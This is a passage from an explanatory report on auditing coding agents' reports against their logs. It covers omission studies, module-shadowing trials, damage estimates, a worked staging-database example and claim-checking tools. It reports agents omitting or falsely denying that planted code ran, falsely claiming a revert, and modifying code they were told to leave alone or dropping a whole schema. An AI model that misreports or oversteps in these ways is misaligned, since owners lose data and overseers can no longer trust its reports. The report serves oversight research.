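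Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims. They used a model to check each claim against the log, and it classified 35.3% as unsupported. Its classifications matched hand coding so poorly that the researchers draw no conclusion from the figure.

### Facts that a reader cannot recover

Counting facts avoids some of the problems with counting actions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested whether someone who reads only an agent's reports can answer questions about its work. They gave agents 37 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task the agent investigated a fault, fixed it, ran tests and then assessed the remaining risks. After each stage, a model extracted facts from the full record of the work and wrote questions about them, which produced 4,799 usable questions. The same model then answered the questions from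 different material, starting afresh each time:

| Material available for answering | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and all the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the model's reasoning | 92.7% |

In one task on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent found a risk in its own fix. For certain kinds of user account, changing the password and then opening the site on a second device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. This condition was in the full record, but a reader could not have learned about it from the progress reports.

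Two people examined 195 facts that readers of the reports had failed to recover. They estimated that the reports mentioned 55% to 59% of such facts without enough detail to answer the question, and left out another 34% to 42%. Xu and colleagues then added a bare mention of such facts to some reports, which made no detectable difference to the score. Adding the evidence as well raised the score by 18.9 percentage points over a bare mention. A line such as "removed some old files" is likewise a bare mention, because the owner still has to check the log to learn which files are gone.

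The agents could supply most of the missing facts when asked. When the researchers copied a session and put the questions to the agent that had done the work, it answered 93.6% correctly. After a loss, an owner may therefore be able to get a fact the report left out by asking the agent, but the owner has to know what to ask. For example, it makes sense to ask "Did any command delete or overwrite something outside the build folder?" even when the report mentions no deletion.

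The conditions were favourable to the agents. They still had access to their earlier reasoning, and the questions were about recent work in which nothing had gone badly wrong. The researchers had also removed questions that a reader of the full record could not even partly answer.

The study's main weakness is that one model extracted the facts, wrote and answered the questions, and did much of the grading. Questions written from the full record can also favour details found only there, such as the exact name of a test script. To check whether such minor details explained the gap between reports and the full record, Xu and colleagues had two models pick out questions relevant to a supervisor's decisions. The gap was still 36.1 points on the questions that both models picked. The 37 tasks were also not randomly selected, and hard ones were under-represented.

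### Silence and denial in controlled trials

Researchers can check reports from real sessions only against the records that survive, but a laboratory experiment can include a monitor that the agent cannot alter. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran 90 such trials with 15 models. They are a different team from the one that sampled the 435 reports.

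The trials used a technique called module shadowing, which exploits the way Python finds code. Python programs often import modules, which are files of ready-made functions, and Python may look for them in the current folder before its own library. The researchers placed a file with the same name as a standard module in the agent's folder. If a program loaded this file by mistake, the file wrote a harmless marker to the disk and then passed control to the real module, so the agent's task continued normally. Each agent had an ordinary data-processing task, and a monitor outside its environment recorded every change to the files.

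The planted code ran in 62 trials. In 49 of them, the agent's final report did not mention the problem. The other 13 reports mentioned it, but in three of them the agent denied that the code had run. The monitor had recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs in those three trials.

Omission was thus far more common than false denial. Failure to notice the file does not explain all of the omissions. In 28 of the 62 trials, the agent correctly described the shadowing at some point during its work, but at least 15 of those descriptions never reached the final report. An investigator who reads only the last message could miss a warning the agent wrote earlier.

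The three denials are serious because they would probably have reassured a reader. With only 13 reports, however, the true rate of such denials could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 50%. A false denial may also have been an honest mistake, since the planted file let the task continue as usual.

The state of the disk was also misleading. Agents deleted the marker in six of the 62 trials and overwrote it in four, so inspecting the disk later would have shown no sign that the code had run. In another trial the code never ran, but the agent happened to save its own work under the marker's name. Telling these cases apart required both the monitor's history of changes and the logged commands.

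The team ran each model only three times in each of two versions of the test, using one simple harness on a machine cut off from the internet. Some agents may have realised they were being tested. Nobody asked them to report security problems, and the planted code did no damage, so their silence doesn't show that they would stay silent about a deleted database.

### Why estimates of serious damage differ

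Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 GitHub issues, or public bug reports, for safety failures involving 13 coding tools and models. Language models narrowed the issues to 789 candidates, and three people confirmed 547 of them as safety failures. They rated 326 of the failures high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss.

The falsely claimed revert mentioned earlier comes from a September 2025 complaint. A user asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live service hosted on Cloudflare and told it not to modify any existing code. The agent changed the service's configuration file, `wrangler.toml`, and the system failed to start. When the user objected, the agent falsely claimed to have reverted the change and cited a clean result from `git diff`, a command that lists changes. The agent had also added a library without checking that it worked on Cloudflare, which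 crashed the service and forced an emergency rollback. The user reported losing several hours.

Even a genuine blank result from `git diff` would have been weak evidence of a revert. Without further options, the command compares the files with the version staged for the next commit, so it prints nothing once someone has staged or committed the unwanted changes. Running `git diff <commit> -- wrangler.toml`, where `<commit>` is the last commit from before the agent's work, would have shown whether the original settings were back.

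Tang and colleagues give a very different impression of how much damage agents do, classing only 11 of their 16,118 episodes as causing damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent setting up passwordless login changed the configuration of a user-account store hosted by Amazon. The developer wrote that the change had destroyed existing user data and that the agent's next plan would have deleted the store again. The 11 also include an unauthorised software release and a downgrade of some core packages.

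| | Tang and colleagues | Al Hasan and Biswas |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cases | Logged sessions, most of them routine | Bug reports that users chose to file |
| What they counted | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 547 confirmed safety failures |
| Who rated the damage | A language model | Human annotators |
| Serious cases | 11 hard to reverse (0.07%) | 326 high or critical (60%); 170 with data loss (31%) |

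Most of the difference comes from the source of the cases. Developers often object to small things during a session, such as a badly placed button, but few file public reports about them. Someone who has lost a month of work is much more likely to file one.

This effect can be large. Suppose that out of 10,000 sessions, 1,000 have a minor fault and 10 lose data. If one in a hundred users with a minor fault reports it, and half of those who lose data do, there will be 10 reports of minor faults and 5 of data loss. A third of the reports then concern data loss, although it happened in only one session in a thousand. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how often users report each kind of problem.

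The definitions differ too. Al Hasan and Biswas rate damage "high" if it is severe but people can repair it with a lot of manual work, and "critical" only if the harm is immediate and irreversible, so some of their 326 cases would not count as hard to reverse. Their severity ratings also rest largely on users' complaints, which upset users may have written before they finished looking for a backup.

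The count of 11 is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a 100-episode sample. Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with a second model and report that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes. That supports the conclusion that such damage is rare, but not the exact count, since 2% of the 16,118 episodes would be more than 300.

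Ordinary session logs probably miss some of the worst cases. The logs in these studies came from public repositories, so the samples include only sessions whose logs survived and were published. An agent that deletes a project folder also deletes the SpecStory exports in it. Yang and colleagues note a similar gap in SWE-chat, where a session may leave no log if the developer abandons its results.

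### What the samples cannot show about destructive incidents

The figure of 37.24% comes from 435 sessions and describes routine reports such as "the form now works". Tang and colleagues found 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in more than 20,000 sessions, and at that rate the 435 sessions would most likely contain none. Neither this figure nor the others in this section give the probability that an agent's account of a deletion is false.

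An account of a data loss differs from a routine report because it often answers an angry question instead of closing a task, and the harness may have shortened the conversation before the agent writes it. It also contains claims that routine reports seldom need, such as whether the lost data can be restored. None of Yang and colleagues' eleven subtypes of false claim covers this, although a false claim about restoring data was the most dangerous error in the Replit case. The samples don't show whether agents are more or less accurate about deletions than about routine work. They could be more accurate because a deletion command is short and easy to see in the log.

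The collection of complaints contains many more destructive incidents, but it can't show how often agents' reports match their records either. A user whose agent promptly and accurately admitted the damage may have less reason to complain than one whose agent denied everything. Even an exact count of false accounts among the 170 cases of data loss would therefore probably overstate how common such accounts are.

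Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data come closest to what is needed. They found that 1,148 tool calls, or 0.3% of the total, matched patterns for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions and hard resets, though many were probably routine, like clearing a build folder. Someone looking for a deletion would need to know whether agents mention such commands more often than they mention reading a file, and the overall omission rate of about 0.9 doesn't show that.

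Agreement among the studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them share data. Yang and colleagues took both of their samples from SWE-chat, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection, and 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions came from it. About 83% of SWE-chat sessions come from Claude Code, so a behavior specific to that tool could appear in all three studies and look like a general property of coding agents.

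A direct estimate would have to include every session in which a destructive command ran, whether or not the user complained. Researchers could compare the agent's next message in each session with a log stored where the command could not reach it. They would also need to record what the owner eventually recovered, because otherwise a claim such as "the data is gone for good" cannot be checked.

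## Checking an account claim by claim

An investigator has to check each claim in an agent's account separately. More than a third of the reports in Yang and colleagues' sample contained an unfaithful claim, usually among several accurate ones. Even an exact error rate for agents' reports would not identify which claims in a particular report are wrong.

### The procedure

1. Split the account into single claims. Copy the agent's exact words, then write each claim on its own line. Words such as "only" and "so" often hide a second claim. "I removed only the staging table" means that the agent removed that table and also that it removed nothing else, and the two need different evidence.

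2. Label each claim as an action, state, recovery or motive claim.

3. Before searching the log, write down which record would settle the claim and which program writes that record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends fixing this in advance, along with the period the claim covers and the rule for deciding. Otherwise it is easy to accept whichever log line looks relevant. Zhao adapted the method from financial auditing and has not tested it on real cases.

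4. Find the record and check that it concerns the same object, time and environment as the claim. For a state claim, the time should be after the last change that could have affected the result. Read the full output as well. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered the output of a code checker down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean." That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

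5. Mark the claim as supported if a matching record confirms it, contradicted if a record conflicts with it, and unresolved if the records do neither. Note the log line behind each verdict, or the missing record that would settle the claim.

### A worked session

In this invented case, a shop's owner asks an agent to remove an old table called `orders_old` from the staging database. The table belongs to a schema, or named group of tables, called `archive`. The harness logs ten commands:

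| Line | Time | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01 | `psql service=staging -c "SELECT current_database()"` | shop_staging |
| 2 | 14:02 | `npm test` | 48 passed |
| 3 | 14:04 | `psql service=staging -c "\dt archive.*"` | invoices, orders_old |
| 4 | 14:06 | `psql service=staging -c "DROP SCHEMA archive CASCADE"` | Drop cascades to tables invoices and orders_old |
| 5 | 14:07 | `psql service=staging -c "\dt archive.*"` | No tables found |
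| 6 | 14:08 | `sh scripts/clean.sh` | Done |
| 7 | 14:09 | `ls backups` | dev.dump, staging.dump |
| 8 | 14:10 | `pg_restore --list backups/dev.dump` | 14 tables, including invoices and orders_old |
| 9 | 14:11 | `npm test` | 47 passed, 1 failed |
| 10 | 14:12 | `git status` | Nothing to commit |

The command in line 3 lists the tables in the schema, and the one in line 4 deletes the schema with everything in it. Line 8 prints a backup's table of contents.

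The agent then reports: "I removed only the old orders table from staging. I did not touch production. Last night's staging backup is intact. All tests pass. I dropped the whole schema because I thought it held nothing else." These five sentences contain six claims:

| Claim | Kind | What would settle it | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent removed `orders_old` from staging | Action | The command and its output | Supported | Line 4 includes the table, and line 1 identifies the database |
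| It removed nothing else from staging | Action | A complete log of deletions in staging | Contradicted | Line 4 also deleted `invoices` |
| It did not touch production | Action | A complete log from the production database | Unresolved | No logged command names production, but the log does not show what the script in line 6 did |
| Last night's staging backup is intact | Recovery | A test restore of `staging.dump` | Unresolved | Line 8 is a real result from the development backup |
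| All tests pass | State | A test run after the last change | Contradicted | The clean run in line 2 came before the deletion, and a test failed in line 9 |
| It thought the schema held nothing else | Motive | No record could settle it directly | Unresolved | Line 3 had already listed both tables, which counts against the explanation |

The backup claim is the easiest to misjudge. The development backup may contain only test invoices, but the owner could take it as proof that the data is safe because line 8 lists both lost tables. Running the same command on `staging.dump` would still leave some doubt, since a table of contents does not show whether the rows are complete.

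The denial about production needs more evidence than any other action claim in the report. The word "production" doesn't appear in the ten lines, but that isn't enough to confirm the denial. The owner should first read `clean.sh`. Line 10 shows no uncommitted changes, so if Git tracks the script, the latest commit probably contains the version that ran. If the script connects only to staging, the denial is more likely to be true. To confirm it, the owner needs a production database log that is complete for the whole session and contains no change from the agent's machine or credentials.

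A single logged deletion from the agent's session would contradict the denial, even if the rest of the production log were missing. Zhao proves a general version of this asymmetry between contradicting and confirming a claim. Suppose the harness would have logged the same ten lines whether the script deleted production orders or left them alone. No method that uses only those lines can tell which happened, so it cannot soundly confirm the denial.

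### Why "unresolved" is not "false"

If the owner marks the backup claim as false, someone may start retyping invoices while there is a good copy in `staging.dump`. If the owner marks it as supported, someone may delete the other copies. The owner can mark it as unresolved until someone has taken the right next step of restoring `staging.dump` to a separate database and counting the rows.

Zhao describes an invented firm that requires a person's recorded approval before its agent emails a document to an outsider. No surviving record shows approval for one of the emails, but the firm has lost the approval server's log for that hour. Somebody may have approved the email, so Zhao calls the case undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate fault. The same reasoning applies after a deletion, when the agent may have destroyed the log along with the data. Even if the agent is at fault for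 the missing log, that doesn't show that its statements are false.

Researchers define words such as "unsupported" differently, so anyone using their labels in an incident report needs to restate what they mean. Yang and colleagues count both false and unsupported claims as unfaithful, but they note that an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Under that definition, the staging backup claim is probably unfaithful because the agent asserted more than it had checked, though the backup may be good. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, counts a completion report as unsupported only when the records contradict it.

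Some automatic checkers reject any claim they cannot verify. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires each claim to include the location of its evidence, and rejects the claim if it can't retrieve that evidence. In the worked example, it rejects a claim that an agent had emailed a report. This is a sensible way to keep unchecked statements out of a finished document, but an investigator who treated "rejected" as "false" would be asserting that the agent never sent the email, which nobody had established.

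### FaithDetector

Checking by hand is slow when a report has many claims and the log has hundreds of lines. Yang and colleagues built an automatic checker called FaithDetector using OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It receives only the complete report and the conversation and tool records that preceded it, so it cannot rely on a user's later complaint. The model picks out the checkable claims and compares them with the records, using the categories of false claim that the team had found earlier as a guide. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful and gives the evidence and a reason.

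The researchers compared it with the same model given a plain request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They tested both on the 2,356 claims from their hand-annotated sample. The published percentages imply the counts in the first three rows:

| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 63 | 195 |
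| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 on unfaithful claims | 88.91% | 67.92% |
| F1 on faithful claims | 97.21% | 92.93% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that were in fact unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flagged. F1 combines the two, so a low value for either pulls it down. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, giving both groups equal weight even though faithful claims are far more common. A checker that approved everything would be correct on about 79% of these claims, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

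Recall on unfaithful claims is the most useful of these figures for someone investigating a loss. FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and the plain prompt missed two in five. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded them only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the difference and the plain prompt did not.

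FaithDetector's false alarms can be useful too. It flagged a claim that installing some packages had created `package-lock.json`, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim, since a successful installation normally creates that file. That is reasonable for routine work, but after a deletion an investigator would probably want to know that the agent hadn't checked.

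The main doubt is that the annotations, and the matching of alarms to claims, may share errors with the detector, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The same team developed the categories, annotated the reports and built FaithDetector. If the annotators and the detector both accepted a test result from the wrong version of a program, their shared mistake would count as a correct answer. Independent annotators who had not seen the categories could check for such errors.

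The evaluation also left out claims that the annotators could not resolve, and FaithDetector has no verdict for them. Half the claims in the invented session are unresolved. The published scores therefore do not show how FaithDetector would handle the denial about production.

### A judge that accepted too much

Other researchers had much less success with a model as a judge. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first tried to match claims to logged actions by simple rules, such as looking for the same file name. They gave the remaining claims to a language model with the session's actions and asked whether any action supported each one. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts:

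| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model found 67% of the claims supported, compared with 36% by hand. The two agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Given how often each chose "supported", random choices would agree about 45% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

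kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

The judge model's errors mostly favoured the agent. Of the 66 claims it labelled supported, hand coding rejected 37. Of the 33 it labelled unsupported, hand coding accepted only seven. Its "supported" verdicts were therefore much less reliable than its "unsupported" ones.

These results don't contradict FaithDetector's, because the tests were so different. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample contained only claims that the rules could not place, which were probably harder than average. The hand coding also allowed only two verdicts. When the researchers had earlier allowed "partial" as a third, 77% of the judgements were "partial", which means many of the claims were not clear cases. The two teams also used different instructions and different definitions of support.

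Anyone who uses a model to check an account should test the model on a sample of claims judged by hand. After a data loss, a person should also check every "supported" verdict on a claim that would affect the recovery, such as a statement that a backup is intact.

### Linking claims to tool output

Much of the work in checking a claim is finding the relevant part of the log. Several systems from 2026 try to record the link between a claim and its evidence so that a reviewer can follow it directly.

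*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside a Codex session and copies its transcript unchanged. A language model then groups the records into a graph, with links such as "supports" and "checked by". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final message and follow the links to the commands, files and tests behind it. In one case study, an agent added a path-finding function to a Python library. The first version of the function passed a test run, and the agent later fixed how it handled missing points and ran the tests again. The final message mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which test covered which part of the work.

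The copied records are reliable, but Kim and colleagues warn that the model's links can be incomplete or wrong. They present two case studies but no measure of accuracy, so a reviewer should treat a "supports" link as a suggestion and open the record behind it.

A second approach records the evidence while the agent works. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the harness creates a signed receipt for every tool call, using a key that the model does not have. The receipt contains the tool's name, the number of results, selected facts from the output, and digital fingerprints of the input and output. The model labels each claim with a receipt, and a checker compares the claim with that receipt. If a search returned three emails and the model reported five, the checker flags the difference. It can also check a claim that a search found nothing, because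 the receipt should then show zero results.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed responses, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. The system flagged 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. Agents' real errors may be subtler than the inserted ones. A receipt also proves only what the tool returned. In the invented session, the receipt for line 8 would be valid and confirm that a backup listed 14 tables, but the checker would still have to notice that the backup came from development.

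*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method meant to prevent someone from attaching genuine evidence to the wrong claim. Each receipt ties a claim's exact words to a passage in a source, the version of that source, and the steps the agent had taken by then. The checks caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap these parts. But a valid receipt does not mean that the passage supports the claim. In another test, a simple check for shared words accepted all 16 claims written to fool it. The experiments used questions about documents, so they don't show how well the method works on coding sessions.

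Models can also learn to produce the links themselves. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model to attach a record to each sentence of its answers to questions about images. Each record identifies the tool call and labels the sentence as quoting the result, condensing it or drawing an inference from it. A coding agent with this training could label "the staging backup is intact" as an inference, so the owner would know to check it. But the label would still be part of the agent's account and could be wrong.

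### What the links cannot show when the log is incomplete

All these systems depend on a record of the relevant event. If the script in line 6 deleted a hundred tables, Basu's system would create only one receipt because the agent made one tool call. LEDGER marks unfamiliar or missing entries in a transcript, which helps with damaged files but not with events that the harness never logged.

A log protected against tampering can still omit events or contain false entries. A hash chain makes later edits detectable by adding to each entry a fingerprint of the previous one. Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that harnesses write. A hash chain over the harness's own log detected none of the 28 omissions and false entries introduced in the test, because it protected whatever the harness wrote. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

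*Hearsay* also reports that in all 16 agent frameworks examined, the harness was the only program writing the record. The best reader in its tests noticed only half of the alterations the researchers made. To address this, the researchers used a second log of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two logs reveals missing and added entries. But a script's commands to a remote database don't pass between the harness and the model, so the owner in the invented case would still need the production database's own log.

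Omissions are easier to detect if someone knows in advance what the records should contain. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, committed to a list of 30 test runs before starting them. When they withheld the final receipt for one run, their checker marked the coverage as inconclusive instead of passing it. Nobody can list a script's accidental deletions beforehand, but the owner could keep a nightly list of the production tables and their row counts on another system. If a table later disappeared or lost most of its rows, the owner could find the loss by comparing the database with the list, even if no deletion was logged. The comparison would not show which program caused the loss.
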